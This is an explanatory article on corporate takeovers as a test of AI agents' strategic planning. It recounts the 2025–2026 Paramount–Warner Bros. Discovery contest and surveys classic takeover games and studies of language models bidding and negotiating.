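# Corporate takeovers as a test of strategic planning by AI agents

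## How a contested takeover works: the fight for Warner Bros. Discovery

In a corporate takeover, one company (the bidder) gains control of another (the target), usually by buying all or most of its shares. Most takeovers are friendly, meaning that the two boards of directors negotiate in private, sign a contract and recommend it to the target's shareholders. A takeover becomes contested when the bidder persists despite the target board's opposition, or when a rival bidder appears. It can then last a year or more, as bidders, directors, shareholders, courts and competition regulators react to one another.

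Contested takeovers could also be used to test AI agents, which are models that act over many steps through software tools without a person directing each step. Agents now take on long pieces of work, and evaluators want to know how well they plan when a plan takes months to carry out and an opponent is trying to stop it. A contested takeover requires this kind of planning. It is also unusually well documented, because securities law requires the parties to publish much of what they did. No published test is known to put an agent through a whole contested takeover, so the evidence on whether one would work comes from tests of parts of the problem. Those parts are easiest to see in a real case, and the fight for Warner Bros. Discovery, which ran from September 2025 to October 2026, included nearly all of them.

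### The target, the first bids and the auction

Warner Bros. Discovery (Warner) was a Delaware corporation with two halves. One made films and television and ran the HBO Max streaming service, and the other held cable channels such as CNN and Discovery. In June 2025 Warner announced that it would separate them by a spin-off, in which a company gives its shareholders the shares of one of its divisions and that division becomes a separate listed company.

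The fullest record of what happened next is the proxy statement that Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) sent to shareholders on 26 March 2026. A company must send out a proxy statement before it asks shareholders to vote. Warner's includes a dated chronology of bids, board meetings and phone calls. This is one party's account, and Warner filed it after agreeing to sell to Paramount, the hostile bidder. Paramount had complained for months that Warner never engaged properly with its early proposals. Still, a false statement in such a filing exposes a company to lawsuits, and the dates and prices match Paramount's own filings where the two overlap.

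David Ellison is chief executive of Paramount Skydance (Paramount), which owns the Paramount studio and CBS. On 14 September 2025 he offered to buy all of Warner for cash and Paramount stock worth about $19 a share. Warner's board refused eight days later because it thought the price was too low, the Paramount stock was overvalued and the financing was vague. Paramount raised its offer to $22 on 30 September and to $23.50 on 13 October, and the board rejected both.

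The board could say no because judges normally defer to directors of a Delaware company who meet two duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put shareholders' interests ahead of their own. Judges look more closely in two situations that arise in takeovers. Under the *Unocal* decision of 1985, a board that defends itself against a bidder must show that it reasonably saw a threat and that its response was proportionate. Under *Revlon*, decided the next year, a board that is selling control must seek the best value reasonably available. Neither rule obliges directors to accept the offer with the highest price. The duty of loyalty came up early at Warner. On 25 September its chief executive, David Zaslav, told the board that the Ellisons had indicated he would get a pay package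 of several hundred million dollars if a deal went through, and that he had told them it would be inappropriate to discuss it.

Press reports of Paramount's interest prompted calls from other companies, including Netflix and a large media conglomerate identified in the chronology only as Company A. Both wanted the studios and streaming business but held back because of tax. Warner had planned to spin that business off, and selling it, or even negotiating to sell it, around the time of the spin-off could have triggered a tax bill or barred talks for a cooling-off period afterwards. On 20 October the directors decided to spin off the cable channels instead. The studios and streaming business would stay in the original company, where a buyer could acquire it at far lower tax cost. This increased the number of possible buyers, and the next day Warner announced a review of its options that amounted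 to an auction.

Warner's bankers approached 13 possible counterparties, and four bids arrived on 20 November. Paramount offered $25.50 a share for the whole company. Netflix offered $27 a share for only the studios and streaming business, and Warner's shareholders would also keep their shares in the channels, which would be spun off. Company A gave its bid a headline value of $33.25 a share, but most of that was stock in a combined business that did not exist yet, and Warner's advisers ranked it below Netflix's. They set aside the fourth bid, which was for the channels and part of the rest.

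Warner then told each leading bidder what to fix. It told Paramount that its offer was behind on value and that its equity funding needed firm commitments. It told Netflix, among other things, that its regulatory termination fee was too small. A termination fee, or breakup fee, is what one party to a merger agreement owes the other if the deal ends in specified ways. The buyer pays the regulatory kind to the target if authorities stop the deal. Netflix doubled its proposed fee in four days, from $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion, and then raised it to $5.8 billion. Bloomberg's *Netflix’s $5.8 Billion Breakup Fee for Warner Among Largest Ever* (2025) put that at 8% of the deal's equity value, while the average breakup fee in 2024 was about 2.4% of total transaction value. Measured against total transaction value, Netflix's fee was about 7%.

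On 1 December Paramount bid $26.50 in cash, with equity from seven investors, each of whom would pay only if all the others did. Netflix bid $27.75. On 3 December Warner told David Ellison that his offer was not the highest and that his family and its partner, the investment firm RedBird, should stand behind the money. A few hours before the board met on 4 December, Paramount raised its bid to $30 in cash, with a $40.4 billion backstop from a trust belonging to Larry Ellison, David's father and the co-founder of Oracle. Netflix's lawyers wrote that day that their client would sign that evening, and that its offer would lapse if the parties had not signed before the market next opened. At about five o'clock, while the board was still meeting, David Ellison texted Zaslav that $30 was not Paramount's "best and final" offer. Zaslav did not answer, and Warner signed with Netflix that night.

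They signed a merger agreement, the contract that fixes the price and commits both companies to complete the deal if certain conditions are met. Here the conditions included shareholder approval, regulatory clearance and the spin-off. Netflix (2025) valued the deal at $82.7 billion including debt, or $72.0 billion for the shares. At that point, the $27.75 consisted of $23.25 in cash and $4.50 in Netflix stock. Warner could no longer negotiate freely with anyone else, and it would owe Netflix $2.8 billion if it left for another buyer.

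### Over the board's head

After failing to win over the board, Paramount launched a tender offer on 8 December. A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders at a stated price. Paramount again offered $30 per share in cash for the whole company. The target's directors must publish their view of a tender offer within ten business days, but it does not need their approval, and shareholders decide whether to sell.

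Boards have a strong defence against this, called a poison pill. It gives every shareholder except the hostile buyer the right to buy new shares at a deep discount once the buyer's stake crosses a threshold, often between 10% and 20%. The new shares dilute the buyer's stake so much that hardly any buyer crosses the threshold. Delaware's Supreme Court accepted the device in 1985, and directors can adopt one in a day without asking shareholders. No pill appears in Warner's chronology, but a hostile bidder still has to plan for one. That is a common reason for pairing a tender offer with a proxy fight, a campaign to win shareholders' votes against the board, often to replace the directors with people who will remove the pill.

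Warner's directors advised shareholders on 17 December to reject the offer. Much of their objection concerned its financing. The $40.4 billion came from a revocable trust, whose maker can withdraw the assets. The terms capped the trust's liability even for a deliberate breach, and no member of the Ellison family had made a personal commitment. On 22 December Paramount amended the offer to add Larry Ellison's personal guarantee and a larger regulatory termination fee. The board rejected it again on 7 January 2026. In its press release, Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) cited insufficient value, a higher risk that the deal would not close, and the damage to shareholders if it didn't.

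The first of those reasons can hold even though $30 is more than $27.75, because the two bids were for different things. Under the Netflix deal shareholders would also keep the cable channels, so the comparison depended on what a share of the channels would be worth (*g*). At full price the Netflix deal was worth $27.75 + *g*, so Paramount's $30 was better only if *g* was below $2.25.

Warner's own bankers produced estimates both above and below the break-even point. Paramount Skydance's *Proxy Statement* (2026) emphasized the low ones. A discounted cash flow analysis, which values a business by the cash it should generate, gave $0.72 to $1.65, and the average of the methods that reflect a public trading price was $2.19, six cents below break-even. Warner's board had relied on other methods, which compare the channels with similar listed companies and with past acquisitions and which gave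 higher figures.

Paramount also criticized a clause that reduced Netflix's cash price if the channels were separated with less debt than planned, and it told shareholders that they might receive as little as $21.23. That figure is correct if the channels carry no debt. But shareholders would then own channels free of $17 billion of debt, which should make *g* much larger, so Warner's board said that it did not expect the clause to reduce total value. Paramount replied that shares in a declining cable business are a poor substitute for cash. Both points are fair, and calculation cannot resolve the disagreement.

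On 12 January Paramount sued Warner and its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court. It alleged that the board's advice to shareholders had left out material information, and it asked for a fast hearing because its offer was due to expire on 21 January. The court refused the fast hearing on 15 January, and the suit lost most of its tactical value. On 19 January Netflix and Warner replaced the stock in their deal with cash, keeping the price at $27.75 a share. Netflix said the simpler structure would let shareholders vote by April. Paramount responded with a proxy fight. On about 17 February it began mailing a proxy statement that asked shareholders to vote against the Netflix merger at a meeting set for 20 March.

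### The February reversal

By then Paramount had improved its terms without raising its price. On 10 February it offered to pay the $2.8 billion that Warner would owe Netflix, and it added a ticking fee, an extra payment that grows each day a deal stays open past a set date. The next day someone senior at one of Paramount's banks called a Warner director and said that Paramount would raise its offer by a dollar per share if the board agreed to talk, and that this would not be its final offer. The director gave no substantive reply and told management about the call, and management told Netflix.

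The merger agreement allowed Warner's directors to negotiate with a rival bidder only after they made a formal finding about its bid, and by 23 February they had twice declined to make one. Netflix could waive this restriction, and on 17 February it did so for seven days. Netflix called the waiver narrow and presented it as a response to the distraction that Paramount was causing. Under the waiver, Warner had to give Netflix copies of whatever it exchanged with Paramount, at roughly the same time.

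On 21 February Paramount bid $31, with the ticking fee running from 30 September instead of the end of the year and a regulatory termination fee of $7 billion. Warner's board then had to decide whether this was a superior proposal, meaning a rival offer good enough, under the merger agreement's definition, to release the board from its recommendation. On 24 February the directors found that the bid *could reasonably be expected to result in* a superior proposal, which let them negotiate. On 26 February, with Paramount's signatures already in escrow, they found that it *was* one. Netflix then had a period in which it could revise its own terms, but it waived that right the same day and announced that it would not match the offer. Paramount paid the $2.8 billion, and on 27 February it signed a merger agreement with Warner.

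On 18 February another bidder, a Singapore entity called Nobelis Capital, sent Warner a "binding offer" of $32.50 a share in cash, $1.50 more than Paramount would eventually pay. Nobelis said $7.5 billion was already on deposit at J.P. Morgan. Warner's advisers could not find the deposit or confirm that Nobelis owned anything of substance. A banker named in the proposal said he had never heard of it, and Warner took no further action.

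Paramount's offers, as they appear in Warner's chronology, run as follows.

| Date | Price per share | Payment | What else was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Sept 2025 | about $19.00 | 60% cash, 40% stock | |
| 30 Sept | about $22.00 | two-thirds cash | $2 billion regulatory fee |
| 13 Oct | $23.50 | 80% cash | |
| 20 Nov | $25.50 | 85% cash | $5 billion regulatory fee |
| 1 Dec | $26.50 | all cash | seven investors, each conditional on the rest |
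| 4 Dec (tender offer from 8 Dec) | $30.00 | all cash | $40.4 billion backstop from the Ellison trust |
| 22 Dec | $30.00 | all cash | Larry Ellison's personal guarantee |
| 10 Feb 2026 | $30.00 | all cash | ticking fee; payment of Netflix's $2.8 billion |
| 21 Feb | $31.00 | all cash | earlier ticking fee; $7 billion regulatory fee |

Termination fees also make a takeover more expensive for later bidders, and this added cost rose as the contest went on. Netflix's $2.8 billion fee came to about $1.12 for each of Warner's 2.51 billion shares, so Paramount's winning bid cost it roughly $32.12 a share. Under the new agreement, a third buyer would have faced more than double that added cost, about $2.31 a share before some further financing costs. Warner would have owed Paramount $3 billion for leaving, plus a refund of the $2.8 billion.

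### The vote, the regulators and the closing

After the agreement was signed, Warner's shareholders still had to adopt it by a majority of all outstanding shares, or about 1.25 billion votes, so every unreturned ballot counted as a no. They met on 23 April 2026 and approved the merger "overwhelmingly", according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026). They also rejected the payments due to Warner's executives by more than 1.4 billion votes to 307.7 million, but that vote was advisory and had no effect on the deal. Axios put Zaslav's share of the payments at $500 million or more, while TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Shareholders Approve Paramount Merger* gave $887 million.

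In a merger review, competition authorities decide whether a deal may go ahead. In the United States, the parties to a large deal file papers with the federal antitrust agencies under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and then wait. The agencies can lengthen the wait with a "second request", a large demand for documents. In February, before it had any agreement with Warner, Paramount told shareholders that it had already substantially complied with the Justice Department's second request. A bidder that begins its review while still losing shortens the gap between signing and closing, and can advertise the shorter gap to the target's shareholders, as Paramount did.

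The European Commission cleared the deal in July, on conditions. According to *EC conditionally approves Paramount/WBD deal* (Mann, 2026), the Commission found that enough rivals would remain in film production, television and streaming, but it was concerned about the distribution of films to cinemas. In several European countries, Paramount distributed its films through United International Pictures, a joint venture with Universal, and adding Warner's films to the venture would have worsened terms for cinema operators. Paramount agreed to end its stake in the venture in the European Economic Area within 13 months of the deal closing.

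Twelve American states, led by California, posed a harder obstacle when they sued to stop the merger. Hollywood writers were challenging it too, according to ABC News' *Paramount reaches deal with states to settle case challenging Warner buyout* (2026). The states settled on 21 September in return for new commitments, according to *States settle suit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle for $81B deal* (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, 2026). Law360's *Paramount Gets OK On Deal With State AGs Over Merger* reported that a federal judge in California then approved the settlement and spoke of a "good faith approach" to the competition concerns.

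The deal closed on 6 October 2026, and the combined company took the name Skydance. *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (ABC News, 2026) gave the price as $81 billion for the shares, or nearly $111 billion with debt. Because the deal closed six days after 30 September, the ticking fee of $0.00277778 a share per day came to about 1.7 cents a share, or some $42 million on the share count of March. As of December 2026, only integration remains. *Skydance closes Warner Bros deal and will merge its streaming apps* (Dina, 2026) described a company with $82 billion of debt and a plan for a single streaming service. It will take years to find out whether the purchase was a good one.

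### The contest as a planning problem

Many parties could affect the outcome. Paramount, Netflix and Warner's board made most of the moves, but Company A could have improved its bid, Larry Ellison could have withheld his money, and a Delaware judge, the Commission and twelve state attorneys general each had some power to slow or stop a deal. Shareholders could accept a tender offer, vote, or do nothing, which also had legal effect. Others had influence without a formal role. Thousands of film workers signed an open letter against the Paramount merger, and the Trump administration publicly expressed its hopes for a new owner. A planner on Paramount's side had to consider all of these parties at once, since a term that pleased one could alarm another. Foreign investors, for example, made the December bid easier to fund but gave Warner's lawyers a new regulatory concern.

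No party saw the whole position. During the auction, Paramount knew it was behind, but Warner's feedback did not include Netflix's price. Warner did not know how high Paramount would go and kept asking for a best and final offer. Paramount kept signalling that it could offer more, which suggested to Warner's board that waiting might bring a higher bid. After the signing, Netflix's terms became public, so Paramount knew the exact price it had to beat and the fee it had to cover. During the February waiver, Netflix could read Paramount's drafts almost as they arrived. Some of what a party believes in a contest is also false, as with the Nobelis letter, and checking it takes effort that the party could spend elsewhere.

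Some moves in the contest were easier to reverse than others. Paramount could amend its tender offer at any time, and it did so. But once it had publicly named $30, it could not lower its price without embarrassment. Warner could leave its signed agreement with Netflix for a known termination fee of $2.8 billion. A completed spin-off would have been nearly irreversible, and Paramount made its agreement conditional on the spin-off not having happened. Netflix's decision to waive its matching right ended its part in the contest within hours. An agent that treats all of these as steps it can try and then undo would play the contest badly, even if each step looked sensible at the time.

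Feedback was slow and irregular. Warner answered Paramount's first three proposals in about a week each. In the first days of December answers took a day or two, and on 4 December the time available fell to hours. Warner then took 16 days to reply to the amended tender offer of 22 December. Shareholders voted 55 days after the February signing, European clearance came after nearly five months, and the deal closed after 221 days. Some of the most important choices, such as the size of the regulatory termination fee, concerned events more than half a year away. That fee was never triggered because regulators cleared the final deal.

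A machine could check quite a lot of this. It could confirm that a filing met its deadline, that a vote passed the threshold, that a given event triggered a given fee, or that the ticking fee came to 1.7 cents. It could also record that the deal closed and at what price. The value of a bid before closing is another matter, because it depends on a probability. Write *V* for what shareholders receive if the deal closes, *F* for the share price they are left with if it fails, *T* for the termination fee per share and *p* for the chance of closing. Leaving out tax and delay, the bid is worth

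*pV* + (1 − *p*)(*F* + *T*).

If *V* is $30, *T* is $2.31 (Netflix's $5.8 billion spread over Warner's shares) and *F* is an illustrative $20, each ten percentage points on *p* are worth about 77 cents a share. If two advisers differ by 15 points on what regulators will do, their valuations differ by about $1.15 a share, which is more than Paramount's last raise. Some investors specialize in estimating *p*, and their forecasts can be scored afterwards. Deciding whether the directors met their duties, or whether the channels were worth more than $2.25 a share, takes judgment, and competent professionals disagreed about the channels.

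The hardest thing to judge is whether anyone planned well. Paramount raised its price six times and won. It may have felt its way up and avoided paying more than it had to, or it may have erred by holding back on 4 December and losing to Netflix's deadline. Counting the fee, it ended up paying about $2 a share more than it had offered that afternoon. The record does not show which reading is right, because the board also disliked Paramount's financing and its restrictions on Warner's borrowing that day, so an offer of $31 might also have failed. Unlike a real contest, a simulated one could be run again with only that offer changed, provided that its simulated regulators and shareholders behave credibly.

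### Terms for testing agents

Such a contest could be turned into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark like this usually tests an agent, whose score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. In a takeover test, the harness would determine whether the agent can reread a letter it sent three simulated months ago, whether it has a spreadsheet, and how it learns that an offer is about to expire. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a low score may reflect poor planning or only the lack of a place to keep notes.

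Horizon means how far ahead a task runs, and evaluators measure it in working hours, number of decisions or simulated time. These measures can differ widely for the same task. The Warner contest lasted nearly 13 months from first proposal to closing. In that time Paramount made nine priced or amended offers, and bankers and lawyers must have worked many thousands of hours. A simulation described as year-long may therefore require only a handful of decisions, while one that covers a single week of drafting may require hundreds.

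Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a benchmark replayed the Warner contest and an agent playing Paramount bid $31 with a personal guarantee on the first day. The agent might have reasoned its way to that bid, or it might have read the outcome in its training data, a problem that evaluators call contamination. In the second case, the score would measure memory. The scoring rule can also make a test invalid. A rule that gave points for ending up with the company would put Paramount first and Netflix last, but Netflix declined to pay more than it thought Warner was worth and left with $2.8 billion, and plenty of shareholders would call that the better strategy.

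## Takeover games with a known best answer

We can't tell from the Warner contest whether Paramount bid well, because nobody knows what a better bidder would have achieved. Economists have long studied takeovers through games simple enough that a few lines of algebra give the best move. An evaluator can give an agent such a game and score its answer exactly and immediately, without expert graders.

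### One bidder and an owner who knows more

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published the best known of these games, "Acquiring a Company", in 1985, and Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) gives it in full. Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present management, T is worth between $0 and $100 a share, with every value equally likely. Whatever that value is, T would be worth 50% more if A owned it. A must make its offer before the drilling result is known, but T will know the result when it answers and will accept any price at or above its value under present management. What should A offer?

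Most people reason that T is worth $50 on average to its present owners and therefore $75 to A, so a price somewhere between the two should earn A a profit. But A only gets to buy T when T's owners say yes, and they say yes when the company is worth less than the offer. Write *v* for T's value to its owners and *b* for the bid. The owners accept when *v* is at most *b*, which has probability *b*/100. In those cases T is worth *b*/2 on average to them and 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* to A. Since A pays *b*, it loses a quarter of its bid, on average, each time it buys. For bids up to $100, its expected profit is

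(*b*/100) × (0.75*b* − *b*) = −*b*²/400.

If A bids $60, for example, the owners accept 60% of the time. T is then worth $30 on average to them and $45 to A, so A loses an average of $15 per purchase, or $9 per bid. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero, even though T is always worth more to A than to its owners.

More than 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive bid, and most of them bid between $50 and $75. Playing for real money lowered the bids only a little. Practice didn't help much either. Thaler describes a 1987 experiment in which 69 business students played 20 rounds, with money at stake and full feedback after each. Five of them learned to bid a dollar or less. The rest showed no sign of learning, and the average bid drifted up towards the end.

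As a test for agents, this version has an obvious weakness. An agent that is merely timid, or that treats every acquisition as a trap, also bids zero. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman dealt with this in 1994 by moving the range of values, and Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, set out the resulting algebra. If *v* is equally likely to fall anywhere between *X* and *X* + *R*, the bidder's expected profit is

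((*b* − *X*)/*R*) × (3*X* − *b*)/4,

and the best bid is 2*X* in all three of Holt and Sherman's versions. A naive bidder, who ignores what acceptance reveals about the company, bids 1.25*X* + 0.375*R*. Experimenters can therefore choose *X* and *R* so that the naive bid is too high, too low or exactly right.

| Version | Value to the owner | Best bid | Naive bid | What people bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
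| Winner's curse | $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | more than the naive bid |
| Loser's curse | $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | less than the naive bid |
| No curse | $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | roughly the predicted bid |

In the loser's-curse version, the naive bidder assumes that bidding higher just means paying more for the same average company. It overlooks that the extra companies a higher bid would win are more valuable than those a lower bid would win. An agent that has learned to bid low in takeover puzzles passes the winner's-curse version but fails this one.

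An evaluator should score the bids here and ignore the profits. The best bid earns 12.5 cents on average in all three versions, and the naive bid earns 10.7 cents in the two versions where it is wrong. Distinguishing that 1.8-cent difference from luck would take at least hundreds of plays, but a single bid of $3.56 reveals the mistake.

It is less clear that the game tests strategy. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, turned it into an individual choice with no opponent. Cohen and Li report that bidders turned over a card that stood in for the seller, and still overbid. They largely stopped when the experimenters presented a simpler version as an open choice among lotteries. So at least part of the difficulty lies in reasoning about an event that hasn't happened yet, in this case the acceptance of the bid, and has little to do with reading an opponent's mind.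 Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, moves closer to a real negotiation by giving the buyer private information as well.

### Rival bidders and the winner's curse

The same error appears in common-value auctions, where several bidders compete for something that is worth the same to all of them. Each bidder has only an estimate of the value, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated. A bidder that doesn't allow for this suffers the winner's curse, meaning it pays more than the prize is worth or at least earns less than it expected.

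Thaler describes 48 classroom auctions of jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. With six or seven bidders, a bidder should bid lower than with three, because having the highest of seven estimates is stronger evidence of error than having the highest of three. In John Kagel and Dan Levin's experiments, people in larger groups instead bid more aggressively, and lost 88 cents per auction when sound bidding would have earned them $4.68. Richard Roll suggested in 1986 that overbidding explains why, in real takeovers, the target's shareholders gain a lot and the buyer's gain little or nothing.

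Competitive takeover auctions can also be solved exactly if they are small. In the main game solved in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026), two bidders receive private, noisy signals of a target's value and submit sealed bids. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither bidder can gain by deviating alone. Naboulsi measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the average amount that each player could gain by switching to its best reply. An evaluator could score an agent the same way by asking for its bid at every possible signal, which is feasible when there are only a handful of signals.

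The signals stand for due diligence, the investigation a bidder pays for before it commits. A bidder's equilibrium profit was 0.93 in the game's units with a perfect signal and 0.30 with a useless one. Information is worth buying up to a point, and the best amount to buy falls as its price rises. An evaluator could ask an agent how much information to buy as well as what to bid, and mark both answers.

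To compare solving methods, Naboulsi scored each bidder by its profit minus its rival's, which changed the bidders' incentives. A bidder with a useless signal scored almost nothing (0.002) on that measure, but earned 0.30 when both sides pursued their own profit. A benchmark that ranks agents by who finishes ahead therefore needs a different answer key from one that scores each agent on its own profit.

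The exact methods work only for games with few signals, because each extra signal multiplies the number of situations a bidder must plan for and the table of strategies grows exponentially. For larger games, Naboulsi trained a second program to look for profitable replies to a strategy. Finding one shows that the strategy is flawed, but the program may miss replies that a better search would find, so the method gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

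### Why small shareholders turn down a good offer

A tender offer creates a different problem, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart analysed in 1980. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 now and would be worth $120 under a bidder's management. The bidder offers $110 a share, on condition that it receives a majority. The bidder and the shareholders could each gain at least $10 a share.

Someone who owns 100 of a company's 100 million shares has too few to decide whether the offer succeeds. If it fails, the bidder returns any shares tendered to it, so the holder has $100 a share whether or not they tendered. If it succeeds, a holder who sold has $110 a share and one who refused has shares worth $120 each. The holder therefore does at least as well by refusing, whatever the others do. When all the small holders reason like this, the offer fails and they all keep shares worth $100. This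 is the free-rider problem, in which each holder wants the others to sell so that it can share in the improvement. An offer of $119 has the same problem. At $120 holders have no reason to refuse, but the bidder makes nothing on the shares it buys and still has to pay its bankers and lawyers.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1986 how a stake bought beforehand, called a toehold, can make a bid worthwhile. Suppose the bidder already owns 5 million shares, or 5% of the company, which it bought at $100. It can now offer the full $120 for the rest. It makes nothing on the shares it buys at that price, but its original shares gain $20 each, or $100 million in total, so the bid is worthwhile if making it costs less than that. In general, if the bidder has a toehold of fraction *a* in a company with *N* shares, each of which would gain *z*, a bid is worthwhile if making it costs less than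 *azN*.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the small shareholders also don't know how large the improvement will be and must infer it from the bid. A bidder with a large stake profits even from a modest improvement, so its bid is weaker evidence of a big one, and shareholders will accept a lower price. This is the same reasoning as in the acquiring-a-company game with the roles reversed, since the sellers must now work out what the buyer's bid reveals.

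A toehold also matters in an auction. In Naboulsi's version, a bidder with a toehold buys only the remaining shares if it wins, and sells its stake at the rival's price if it loses. If a bidder with a 10% stake loses to a rival who pays $30 a share, it receives the equivalent of $3 for every share in the company. At equilibrium, the toehold mainly raised the value of the bidder's position and had less effect on its bids.

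### How language models have done

Nobody appears to have published a test of current language models on the acquiring-a-company game or its loser's-curse version. The closest evidence comes from common-value auctions, and most of it is about old models.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in three-bidder auctions. They measured the average gap between a model's bid and the equilibrium bid, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. In common-value auctions where the winner pays its own bid, the gap was 60% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated a gap of 48% for people, reconstructed from published results. These three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are out of date.

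When each bidder knew exactly what the prize was worth to itself, the bids of GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, were within 0.1% of equilibrium on average. In the common-value version, the gap was 30%. The model could evidently work out how far to bid below a known value, but it didn't correctly allow for what winning would reveal about the prize's value. This finding rests on only 30 bids, and larger models may well have overcome this problem. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents, which lowered their bids somewhat but still suffered the winner's curse when valuations were high.

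A broader survey of biases gives some reason to expect improvement. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sixteen questions that psychologists had designed to expose human errors. Ten were about beliefs, such as how to use base rates, and six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Larger and newer models were more rational on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each. Larger and newer models were also more human-like on the preference questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six. Acquiring a company is mainly a problem about beliefs, so by this pattern larger models should do well at it. But these models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions are so famous that the models' training data probably contained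 the answers.

Current models can easily do the game's algebra. No one has tested whether an agent would think to condition on acceptance when it is given a set of documents and told to prepare an offer, with no hint that the task contains a puzzle.

### Bargaining against a calculated equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied more recent models in a game with several rounds. A seller, who can make a product for $30 a unit, negotiates with a retailer that will sell it for $60. The retailer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller knows only that both are equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of its profit that remains after each extra round. At 0.9, a side keeps 81% of its profit from a deal in the third round, and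 at 0.4 it keeps 16%.

The authors calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best moves given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. They then ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The results below are from the main set, in which each model bargained against a copy of itself.

| | Models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
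| Negotiations that reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible profit, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible profit, with delay priced in | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models lost profit by haggling, and the strongest models haggled most. They would have scored close to perfect on a benchmark that counted only agreements. The flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) agreed every time and found almost all the available profit, but took 3.25 rounds on average. After subtracting the cost of delay, they kept 65.3% of the possible profit, about the same as the weakest group's 65.4%. However, the flagships never accepted contracts that lost money for one side, whereas the weakest models did so in 19.2% of cases.

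How much the delay matters is debatable, because the agents exchanged offers in seconds and the cost of waiting was only a number in their instructions. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. But in a real takeover delay costs money, as Paramount's ticking fee showed, and an agent told this cost should take it into account. Any longer test would need to monitor the models' habit of holding out for another round.

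Using an equilibrium as an answer key also has a drawback. In the acquiring-a-company game, the owner follows a fixed rule, so a bid of zero is always best. An equilibrium strategy, however, is only sure to be best against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. Against a model that always rejects the first offer, a good negotiator might open with a worse offer and settle in round two, and the benchmark would count the extra round as a failure. The 66.2% therefore describes pairs of models bargaining together and doesn't measure how well either one responded to its opponent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models in a tournament, without a calculated optimum.

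### Recall or calculation

Contamination is a particular risk with textbook games, which have been in print for decades. Earlier studies had found that models choose well in named games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. When *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested models on random payoff tables without names or stories, success fell to 34% with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Additional training produced a model that did calculate its answers, and it coped with unfamiliar games until they reached about twelve actions per player.

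Evaluators can check whether a model is recalling a known answer by altering the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses one variant that changes the story and labels but keeps the payoffs, and another that changes only the payoffs, so that the well-known answer is no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some points and the other can refuse, which normally leaves both with nothing. The altered version gives the responder 40 points for refusing, so a model that still accepts 30 is repeating the well-known answer.

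The "Acquiring a company" game is easy to alter in this way. Suppose one digit changes, so that T is worth 2.5 times as much to the bidder instead of 1.5 times. A company bought at price *b* is then worth 1.25*b* on average, so expected profit becomes +*b*²/400 and the best bid rises from zero to $100, where it earns $25. An agent that remembers the famous answer bids zero, and one that reasons like a typical human subject also bids too little. By changing the numbers, an evaluator could generate thousands of versions and calculate the best bid for each.

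An exact answer key can also help locate an error. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave six small open models 432 bidding problems for which a calculator could find the best bid, and stopped their reasoning at fixed lengths. The researchers parsed the reasoning and compared it with the calculator's result, so they could separate the value lost in the reasoning from the value lost when the model stated its answer or through the researchers' own procedure.

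### What the simplification removes

Takeover law can reverse the answers. In the free-rider game, a shareholder refuses $110 to keep a share worth $120. In practice, a bidder that wins control usually follows its tender offer with a merger that buys out the remaining shareholders, often at the same price, so refusing gains little. Paramount eventually acquired Warner through a merger, where a majority vote binds everyone, and no shareholder could stay in and collect the improvement. An agent that knows this might advise small shareholders to accept the $110, and an evaluator using an answer key written for the textbook game would mark this good legal advice as an error. The evaluator has to state the legal rules or build them into the payoffs.

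Players in these games also have almost no use for language. T's owners can only accept or refuse. They can't ask for a personal guarantee or explain that the financing looks weak. Naboulsi's bidders each submit a single bid at the same time, so they can't scare off a rival with a high opening bid or send a hint like David Ellison's text message that $30 was not final. Liang and Xu's agents do exchange messages, but they can agree only on a quantity and a payment.

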